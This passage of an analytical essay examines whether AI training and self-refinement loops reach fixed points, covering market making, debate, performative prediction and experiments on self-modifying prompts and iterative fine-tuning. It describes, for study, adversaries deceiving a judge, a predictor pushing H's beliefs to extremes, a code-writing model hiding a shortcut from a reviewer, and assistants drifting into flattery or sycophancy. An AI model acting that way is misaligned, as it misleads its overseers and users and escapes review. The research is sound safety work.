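That belief can still be false. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments may convince H more than any true ones, even after H has heard all the counterarguments. A commenter, Ofer, described an adversary whose first argument changes H's mind and also persuades H not to read anything else. The estimate then never changes, so the process has converged. This resembles cousin_it's universal answer in HCH, but ranking the questions doesn't help here, because H reads the adversary's arguments even on the simplest questions.

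Hubinger's main defence is cross-examination. A later adversary can question the version that wrote an argument, inspect its internal workings and report any lie it finds. If H always learns about the lies, they stop changing the estimate and training no longer rewards them. But this only works if the adversary can detect the lies and explain them to H, and if H keeps reading.

### What can the judge check?

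The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in the comments, which was that market making requires H to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, whereas in a debate between two models H only has to recognise which of two arguments is better.

Suppose H can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half, and the opponent picks a half whose sum it disputes. After ten steps, one number is left, which H can check. In market making, H has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so H needs to see all 1,023 additions. Shah compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs.

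Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers. H would accept only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the adversary may show that number. For a longer list, it may state that the predictor gives x and y for the two halves and that x + y = z. If the predictor is right about both halves, the adversary can argue only for the correct total. By induction on the length of the list, a predictor whose answers no argument can change is right about every list. This is the proof of the rank theorem, with length as the rank. Hubinger thought it extends to every problem that some program can decide in finite time.

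Shah objected that H would then rely on predictions that H cannot check, and that these could support each other in a circle. For example, the predictor might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by saying that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by saying that 8 − 5 = 2, though both are false. Another commenter suggested that H would find a direct calculation more convincing than a roundabout one, so correct answers would spread from easy questions to harder ones. Shah agreed that this could work for arithmetic, but for most questions it isn't clear what the simpler case would be. Hubinger granted that amplification has the same problem, and added that whatever selects among HCH's fixed points may then have a large effect on the result.

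Debate offers a partial remedy, because an opponent can point out a circular argument that is short enough to fit in the transcript. One commenter also proposed that H distrust any disputed claim by default, and that a debater be able to give up some of its score to have the claim examined further. An honest debater whose argument ends in facts that H can check would do this a few times and win, while a debater with a circular argument would keep losing score without ever reaching such a fact.

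### When silence pays

Shah also doubted that a stable estimate always exists. If the adversary can respond to every answer, including the true one, with something that changes H's mind, no answer is stable. For instance, the adversary could claim that it randomly picked two numbers from a list of 100 and got 20 and 30, so the sum of the list is about 2,500, when it really picked two of the largest numbers and the sum is about 1,000. Hubinger answered that the adversary could expose the trick in its next argument, so the trick would not benefit it in the long run.

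The adversary can also gain by saying nothing. Shah's example used many coins, but one coin is enough. Both models can see that it shows heads, but H can't, and gives heads a probability of 1/2 unless the adversary reveals the coin. Suppose the adversary has one turn. If the predictor says 1, the adversary earns nothing by revealing the coin, because H then agrees with the predictor, but earns 0.5 by staying silent, because H stays at 1/2. So the adversary learns to stay silent, and the predictor learns to say 1/2. The adversary can then earn 0.5 by revealing the coin, so it learns to do that, the predictor goes back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

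The only equilibrium is an estimate of 3/4, where the adversary reveals the coin half the time. The predictor then gives 75 per cent probability to something it can see is true. More turns reduce this error. With k turns, the equilibrium estimate at the start is 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is 7/8 for two turns and about 0.9995 for ten. This supports Hubinger's hope for long runs, at least when one fact settles the question. Shah was more concerned about questions that involve far more facts than the transcript can hold.

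Hubinger replied to the coin example that the adversary should treat the predictor as fixed, and should not stay silent to influence what the predictor learns. But with one coin and one turn, the adversary benefits from staying silent even against a fixed predictor that outputs 1.

### A test with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making on 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker made a claim, gave its reasons and assigned the claim a probability. The trader then wrote an argument to shift that probability as far as possible, and the market maker judged again after seeing all the trader's arguments so far. A run ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another.

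The questions covered common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) and two parts of a test of moral judgment (ETHICS). The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first judgment to the last.

| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
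| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(Gho and colleagues give −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but that average leaves out GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.5 points.)

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test and fell in 22. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for Qwen3 14B on the justice test, and the largest loss was 3.5 points, for Llama 8B on the commonsense test. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that these models can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change their answers.

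These results are only weak evidence about Hubinger's equilibrium. The researchers prompted the models instead of training them with the two rewards, and used the market maker's own opinion in place of a human's. The baseline was a single judgment, so some of the gain may come from more time to think. Gho and colleagues also note that every question had two possible answers, and that they did not test deliberately deceptive models.

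Their stopping rule can also end the process before the probabilities have settled. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 satisfy it, although one more step of the same size would reverse the answer. So do 0.45, 0.6 and 0.45, where the answer has already changed twice.

### Predictions that come true because H believes them

If H treats the predictor's estimate as evidence, the estimate can help cause the belief it predicts. Suppose that when the predictor gives probability p that H will consider the bridge safe, the probability that H actually does so is 3p² − 2p³, and each round trains the predictor on H's new belief. The earlier majority vote among three copies follows the same formula.

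The change in one round is 3p² − 2p³ − p = p(2p − 1)(1 − p). It is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, negative between 0 and 1/2, and positive between 1/2 and 1.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |

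Near 1/2, each round multiplies the deviation from 1/2 by about 1.5, so a starting deviation of one in a million exceeds 0.1 after 29 rounds. In practice the process therefore ends at 0 or 1. At either value, the prediction matches H's belief exactly, so the predictor's perfect accuracy is no evidence about the bridge.

Hubinger wanted the predictor to forecast what H would believe if the forecast had no influence. That would remove this loop. But market making can handle long sums only if H relies on the predictor's other answers, which makes H's beliefs depend on the predictor again.

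### When does retraining converge?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of models that influence the data on which they are later retrained. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Each round finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ), where the loss measures the model's error. A stable point is a fixed point of this retraining. The convergence theorem has three conditions:

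- The loss is γ-strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least a fixed amount γ, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.
- The loss is β-jointly smooth. Its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- The data are ε-sensitive. If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.

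A change of size s in the model then changes the data by at most εs and the slope of the loss by at most βεs. Because the loss is γ-strongly convex, its minimum moves by at most βεs/γ. Retraining is therefore a contraction if ε < γ/β, and by Banach's theorem it converges to the same stable point from any starting model.

For squared error, γ/β = 1. In the bridge example, ε is 1.5, the steepest slope of 3p² − 2p³, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose instead that H gives half the weight to independent evidence, which supports a probability of 0.8, and half to the earlier formula. Then ε = 0.75, and every starting model now leads to about 0.88, which is more confident than the independent evidence justifies.

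Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any condition is missing. Suppose the model is a single number θ and the outcome is 1 + εθ. With squared error, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, θ approaches 2. If ε = 1, θ grows by 1 every round and there is no stable point. If ε = 2, the stable point is −1, but from any other starting value, θ moves away from it without limit.

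A stable model may not have the lowest possible error once we count its effect on the data. In a version of another of their examples, a model with parameter θ predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θ, and the event then happens with probability 0.6 + 0.25θ. The stable prediction is about 0.63, which matches the event's true frequency. Predicting 0.7 gives a lower squared error, the lowest possible, even though the event then happens only 65 per cent of the time. This is because the higher prediction makes the outcome less uncertain. A predictor trained to take its influence on H into account would have a similar incentive to make H's beliefs more extreme.

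*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still states the convergence theorem with the same three conditions. Other researchers have changed the setting or the algorithm. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters, which suits networks because very different parameters can produce the same predictions. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, reuse data from earlier rounds. They prove that this method converges for a broader class of problems and can converge faster than any retraining that uses only the latest data.

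Reusing data also stops the cycle under the earlier negating rule, where H believes the opposite of each prediction. With an equal mixture of data from the last two rounds, the predictions are 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.45, 0.575 and so on, approaching 1/2.

### Learning from approval with the wrong model

A model can also get stuck because it misunderstands H's reactions. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents whose picture of the world cannot represent the truth. Such an agent adopts the beliefs that best fit the data its own actions produce, then chooses the best action given those beliefs. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is the best choice under some belief that best fits data produced by actions in the set. The largest such set is a greatest fixed point, like the one in which two models keep each other's certificates. Under the theory's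 conditions, this largest set contains every action the agent settles on or keeps returning to.

In a small example built on this framework, the outcome depends on the rewards. An assistant can flatter users or be honest. It observes the approval rate only for what it currently does, and it wrongly assumes that the approval rates for flattery and honesty must add up to 100 per cent.

| Approval of flattery | Approval of honesty | What the assistant does |
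|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | continues with whichever it starts with |
| 70% | 40% | ends up flattering |
| 40% | 70% | ends up honest |
| 40% | 30% | alternates between the two |

In the first row, an assistant that flatters gets 60 per cent approval and estimates that honesty would get 40 per cent. Honesty would actually get 90 per cent, but the assistant never corrects its estimate. Xu and colleagues likewise predict that flattery can be either a stable state or part of a cycle, depending on the rewards, and they report the predicted patterns in six families of language models.

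### An equilibrium can exist without training reaching it

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself has a fixed point, even if the map is not a contraction. For example, if F is a continuous map from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, then F(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it must be 0 somewhere in the interval. A fixed point therefore exists if policies assign probabilities to answers on a finite list of questions, and the probabilities after a round depend continuously on those before it.

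Kakutani's theorem allows a round to have several equally good results. Each point must have a non-empty, closed, convex set of results. If a sequence of points converges, and a sequence of their results also converges, the limit of the results must be a result of the limit point. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some point belongs to its own set of results. In games, the results are the players' best replies, which often tie, and a fixed point is an equilibrium in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

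Neither theorem guarantees that repetition reaches the fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a stable point exists if the loss is continuous and convex, the data are ε-sensitive for some ε, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. In one of their examples, these conditions hold but repetition doesn't converge. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is yθ. The stable point is 0. But if θ starts positive, y is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round moves θ to 1, and θ then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

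Opposing models can cycle in the same way. Suppose a model that writes code can hide a shortcut in one of two files, and a reviewing model has time to read only one. The writer wins if the reviewer picks the wrong file. This game is called matching pennies. Let a be the probability that the writer uses the first file minus the probability that it uses the second, and define b the same way for the file the reviewer reads. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the reviewer's average score is ab and the writer's is −ab. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, where both models choose each file with equal probability.

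If both models take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, a becomes a − 0.1b and b becomes b + 0.1a. Each round multiplies a² + b² by 1.01, so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01. After 100 rounds the distance has grown by about 64 per cent (a factor of 1.01⁵⁰), provided neither model has reached the limits of ±1. The point (a, b) also circles the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds.

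Smaller steps make the outward spiral slower, and in the limit of continuous learning it becomes a closed loop. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied players who continuously choose the mixture of options with the highest total payoff so far, minus a penalty that discourages extreme mixtures. They proved that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, if some equilibrium uses every option, then from almost every starting point the strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

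The proof tracks the differences between the options' total payoffs. As the players learn, any region of starting points keeps its volume, so it cannot shrink to a single equilibrium. Another quantity, the counterpart of a² + b² in the two-file example, also stays constant and keeps the differences bounded. A theorem of Henri Poincaré from 1890 then implies the repeated returns.

If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and keep moving among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which no player randomises. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also found cycles in networks of more than two competitors. These cycles do not require a judge with circular preferences, because each player's goal stays the same throughout.

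In two-player games of this kind, the players' average strategies over time approach an equilibrium, because each player's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. If the players learn in separate rounds instead of continuously, the usual guarantee requires the learning steps to shrink over time.

But the latest model may be far from the average. If a and b move round a circle of radius 0.8, their averages approach 0, yet at some moments the writer uses the first file 90 per cent of the time. Developers could reproduce the average behaviour by deploying a randomly chosen saved version for each task. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not generally reproduce it. In the discussion of market making, Shah thought one could prove that self-play in debate converges to equilibrium because one side's gain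 is the other's loss. Under these learning rules, the averages converge to equilibrium, but the current models may not.

### What does debate theory guarantee?

In a recursive debate, one model defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, its opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat this until H can judge the disputed claim. A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but neither model can find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both models know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest model cannot tell which to dispute.

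In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the models different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims, and the estimator only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover earns points if the next level of the debate supports this, and H judges the claims at the bottom. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of q ranges a probability of 1/q of containing a factor. The prover can't expect to earn points by challenging these estimates because it doesn't know where the factors are either.

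An honest prover also needs an argument whose conclusion is unlikely to change because of small errors in its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. For a proof with 20 steps that must all be right, ρ = 20. An earlier version of the theory defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

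The main result for training concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then gives its best reply. If, for nearly all questions, the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. "Correctly" means in agreement with H's judgments at the bottom of the debate, so the answers can still be wrong if H makes systematic errors.

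The definition of "approximate" is strict. With d levels of subclaims, it requires that neither player can gain as much as ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing strategy. For 95 per cent accuracy, ρ = 4 and three levels, this limit is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, although a single judgment by H can be worth nearly 1 point. The prover's ability and the argument's stability may each fail on at most one question in 25,600. The bound on the estimator's size contains the square of 25,600, about 655 million, though a smaller estimator may be enough in practice.

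The theorem describes equilibria but does not show whether training reaches one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that developers can use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but they do not prove that any method does so for language models. Their proof constructs a good estimator by repeated gradient steps, a procedure they note nobody can run because each step requires the true answers. Like Kakutani's theorem, the proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. They mention 2023 work on learning algorithms for debate-like games with enormous numbers of strategies.

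They advise updating the estimator several times for every update of the prover. The game with two files shows why this might help. If the reviewer always finds its best reply before the writer moves, it reads whichever file the writer uses more often. Each step of 0.1 then moves the writer closer to a = 0 until it is within 0.1, where it stays. The reviewer keeps switching between the files, but the writer no longer circles.

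Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers can tell from the prover's average score whether training has succeeded. An honest prover with stable arguments can secure a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or about 0.004 in the example above, while a good estimator keeps the score of a prover that often answers wrongly below that. But a dishonest prover can score well against an estimator that has not learned its best reply, so a high score is good evidence of success only if developers have separate evidence that the estimator is strong.

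## What have language models done when run in such loops?

The theorems compare complete policies, but researchers who run language models in loops can observe much less. They may see a model declare that it has finished, measure how similar its successive texts are, track a score, or test how the model behaves. None of these observations is enough to show that the process has reached a fixed point.

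| Observation | Why there may still be no fixed point |
|---|---|
| the model declares that it has finished | another attempt from the same state might change something |
| successive texts are nearly identical | small changes can add up |
| a score has stopped rising | answers that the score ignores may still change |
| answers to test questions stay the same | answers to other questions may change |

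A changing text does not rule out a fixed point either, because two differently worded prompts can lead a model to give the same answers.

### Small steps and large total changes

Researchers often represent a text as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If each round turns the arrow by 5 degrees in the same direction, successive texts have a similarity of 0.996, but after 18 rounds the similarity to the first text is 0. After 72 rounds the arrow is back where it began, so comparing that text only with the first would not show that the arrow had moved in every round.

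By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of the step sizes. A hundred steps of size 0.01 add up to 1 if they all go the same way and typically to about 0.1 if their directions are independent. They can also cancel completely.

For this reason, *SAHOO* measures drift from the initial model. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted average of changes in meaning (weight 0.38), the distribution of recent responses (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). In the example, where the text turns by 5 degrees each round, the meaning component is only about 0.002 per round when measured from the previous text, but it reaches 0.5 after 18 rounds when measured from the first text.

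In the experiment, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. Feedback passed from one round to the next through the prompt, and the model's weights stayed the same.

| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Mean drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

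On average, drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. But the program halted any run whose drift passed the threshold, so the low averages partly reflect the stopping rule. The drift index also rises when a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and it cannot detect a fault that the initial model already had.

The program counted a task as converged if quality changed by less than 0.01 in three successive rounds. A task that gained 0.009 every round would pass that test, yet over 20 rounds it would gain 0.18, more than the average gain on any of the three sets of tasks. The published results are also inconsistent. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged, 173 of 189, as both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent (the second is correct), and it attributes 117 falls in quality to a single task, though no task ran for more than 20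 rounds. The study is more useful for its method of measuring drift than as evidence that such loops converge.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation about how to behave. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it read its current prompt, drafted replacements and tried them out in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted a draft as the next version or declared convergence.

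Each run gave a model one of three instructions. The first, "freedom", set no goal. The second asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked it to create a better version of itself. Each combination of model and instruction had three runs, for 54 in all, and each run was normally limited to 20 versions.

| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Average final version | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
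|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop. The average in the table counts that run as 20 versions. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction, but stopping also varied with the instruction. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs under "freedom", 9 under "happiness" and 7 under "improvement".

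When a model declares convergence, one round has left its prompt unchanged. The models' outputs were partly random, so a second attempt from the same prompt might have ended differently. Stopping is also weak evidence of quality, because a model that rejects every draft makes every prompt a fixed point. But frequent rejection did not guarantee a stop. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44 per cent of its drafts and stopped only twice.

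Stroganov measured the similarity of successive prompts as the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number that appear in either prompt. For GPT-4o, the median was between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the instruction. With the "improvement" instruction, about 30 per cent of the distinct words were new at each step, but the prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the long run. In one step, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" but kept the same eight sections.

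GPT-5.1's prompts were much more stable under "happiness" and "improvement", with similarities mostly from 0.85 to 0.99. But under "happiness" the prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. Growth from 400 to 2,800 words over 19 rounds is about 11 per cent per round. If all the added words were new, successive prompts would have a similarity of 0.90, but the first and last would have a similarity of only 0.14.

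Gemini-3 Pro came closest to a cycle. In one "happiness" run it adopted a series of personas, each of which criticised the one before. The Weaver appeared in versions 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20. The wording and intervals varied, so the cycle was not exact. The run resembles the case of the overseer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since each change looked like an improvement on the last version.

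To test whether accepted changes were improvements, Stroganov had five of the models answer some of their own test questions again, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. Stroganov left out Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available. Each model then chose the better of its two answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

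| Model | First version compared with no prompt: better / worse / no clear difference | Later versions compared with the previous one: better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

Most of the Claude models' gains came from having a prompt at all, and there were too few later changes to assess. GPT-5.1's later changes more often made answers worse, and the judge repeatedly preferred the older, more concise answers.

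The audit cannot establish whether GPT-4o's behaviour was stable while its prompt continued to change. In all 20 of its comparisons, GPT-4o's verdict reversed when the order of the answers was reversed. Random choices would produce this result only about one time in a million, so answer position must have strongly influenced the verdicts, which could hide small differences in quality. The audit also compared each version only with its predecessor. Changes too small to notice one at a time might be obvious between version 1 and version 96.

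Stroganov also compared the values named in the final prompts, using 14 groups of keywords. The average overlap was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. All runs started from an empty prompt, so the experiment does not test whether the end point depends on the start. For each of the five models still available, the final prompts were closer to the values that model named without a system prompt than to the values other models named. The loop may therefore have mostly brought out tendencies the models already had.

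Each condition had three runs, so one different outcome would change its convergence rate by 33 percentage points. Like SAHOO's loop, this one changed prompts but not weights, so it provides little evidence about the effects of repeated training. All four companies have since released newer models.

### Self-critique without new information

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, repeatedly asked three small models to improve their own answers. The 144 sequences ran for ten iterations each and covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received at the third iteration one piece of outside information, such as the result of a calculation or a factual check.

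DeVilling measured the change between successive answers by edit distance, the amount of text that must change to turn one answer into the next, scaled to their length. The table shows the sequences run without outside information.

| Model | Change in iterations 1–2 | Change in iterations 6–7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
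| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| average | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

Accuracy in arithmetic and programming stayed the same or fell slightly. DeVilling concludes that models without outside information approach a fixed point, which need not be correct. The measurements support this more for Claude 3 Haiku than for the other models. The changes stopped shrinking after about the sixth iteration, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was then still changing its answers by about 0.17 each time. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences met DeVilling's criterion for a plateau, which is an average change below 0.05 over three iterations. Only 4 met a stricter limit of 0.02.

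In the sequences with an outside check, the change between answers, measured by edit distance, rose 28 per cent, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after it. New information therefore altered the text, but edit distance does not measure whether it corrected anything.

The refinement chains of Wu and colleagues raised accuracy without outside information, so DeVilling seems to go too far in calling the loss of progress a structural limit of self-correction. DeVilling tested only cheap models that were already old in 2025, and suggests repeating the study with stronger ones.

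### Passing text along a chain

Paraphrasing gives a clearer example of cycling. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that repeatedly paraphrase their own output tend to end up alternating between two versions. The same happened when models polished or clarified a text, changed its style from informal to formal, or translated it back and forth. The paper proposes that this happens because a model can easily undo such changes. If it rewrites sentence A as B, then A is also a natural paraphrase of B. In such a cycle, each text differs from the one before it but matches the one two steps earlier.

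Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. The process either settled into a small set of recurring sentences or kept producing new ones for as long as the experiment ran. Whether repetition made the sentences more or less varied depended partly on the first sentence and on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. If there were no randomness and texts had a maximum length, the process would eventually have to repeat itself, but this guarantee is as useless in practice as the earlier one for a finite number of policies.

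*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how chains of translations also distort information. In each round, one or more models translate a document into one or more other languages and then back into the original language. Researchers can therefore compare every version with the original document, since comparing it only with the previous version could miss a gradual loss of meaning.

### Where do chains of learners end up?

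Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a convergence theorem for chains in which each learner learns from the one before. They wanted to explain why human languages share so many features. All learners start with the same prior, which gives a probability for each possible language. Each learner hears sentences from the previous one, updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner.

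Whichever language the first learner speaks, the probability that a later learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability. To see why the prior is a fixed point, suppose that a speaker's language is distributed according to the prior. The probability that the speaker uses language h and produces sentences d is then P(h)P(d | h), which equals P(d)P(h | d). The next learner hears d with probability P(d) and picks h with probability P(h | d). Summed over all d, the probability that the next learner picks h is again P(h).

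Convergence also requires that the chain can get from any language to any other and is not forced into a regular cycle. If learners copied every language perfectly, each language would be what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, and the chain would never leave the language it started with.

In an example with two languages, A has a prior probability of 80 per cent and B has 20 per cent. Each learner hears one sentence, which matches the speaker's language with the probability in the first column. The second column shows the factor by which each generation multiplies the distance from the limit. The last column is for learners who always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random.

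| Chance of a match | Factor per generation | Long-run share of A if learners sample | Long-run share of A if learners choose the most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.11 | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 80% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.94 | 80% | 50% |

More faithful copying makes each step smaller but doesn't change where sampling learners end up. When 99 per cent of sentences match the speaker's language, a chain that starts with B has less than a 5 per cent chance of moving to A in the first generation, yet A's share still approaches 80 per cent. For learners who choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on how often sentences match. At 70 per cent they choose A whatever they hear, and at 90 per cent they choose the language that matches the sentence they heard.

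The earlier formula for fix and break rates gives the limits and factors for two languages if a switch from B to A counts as a fix and the reverse as a break.

According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues applied the theorem to language models in 2024. They proved that if models learn from their prompts approximately by Bayes' rule, repeatedly learning from their own outputs strengthens the biases in their prior. The 2026 paper tests the idea with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and gives each generation 50,000 passages of text from the previous one. It concludes that this much data slows the effect but does not eliminate it.

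The theorem assumes that each learner's only evidence comes from the previous one. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next player. These chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The players could check the messages against the game, while learners in the theorem have no way to recover evidence that an earlier learner lost.

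### Training on a predecessor's outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model is trained on the previous model's outputs. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, or F(F(X)) = F(X). The researchers first trained a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism. They trained each later model on text written by the one before it. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

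Roe and colleagues compared every score with that of the first model to have the trait, and counted a score at least 15 points higher in the fourth cycle or later as amplification. This comparison can detect a gain of 4 points per cycle, which would be hard to tell from noise between neighbouring cycles but adds up to 16 points by the fourth.

In most runs, ordinary supervised training left the trait about as strong as before or weakened it. When models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Small changes in the setup could also stop the growth. A model that started with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became steadily more superstitious, but with 26 examples the trait nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random choices after the first model, the trait never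 grew again. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one eventually produced almost only lucky emojis.

These results fit the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish fairly well. Each cycle of supervised training restarted from the same initial model, so every learner had the same prior, and traits that this prior does not favour should fade. They should fade more slowly with more data, and traits did last longer when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 examples. In some runs a trait persisted for 20 cycles, but we cannot tell whether it had reached a fixed point or was fading too slowly to notice.

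Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each cycle continued from the latest weights, traits reliably grew, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The judge still rated most of these models as fairly coherent, though their sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one configuration where it remained, it stopped after the second cycle.

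Continued preference training moves the model further from the initial model in every cycle, while supervised training only copies the previous model. The experiments used only 12 test questions per trait, small training sets and two model families.

### Several rounds of learning from feedback

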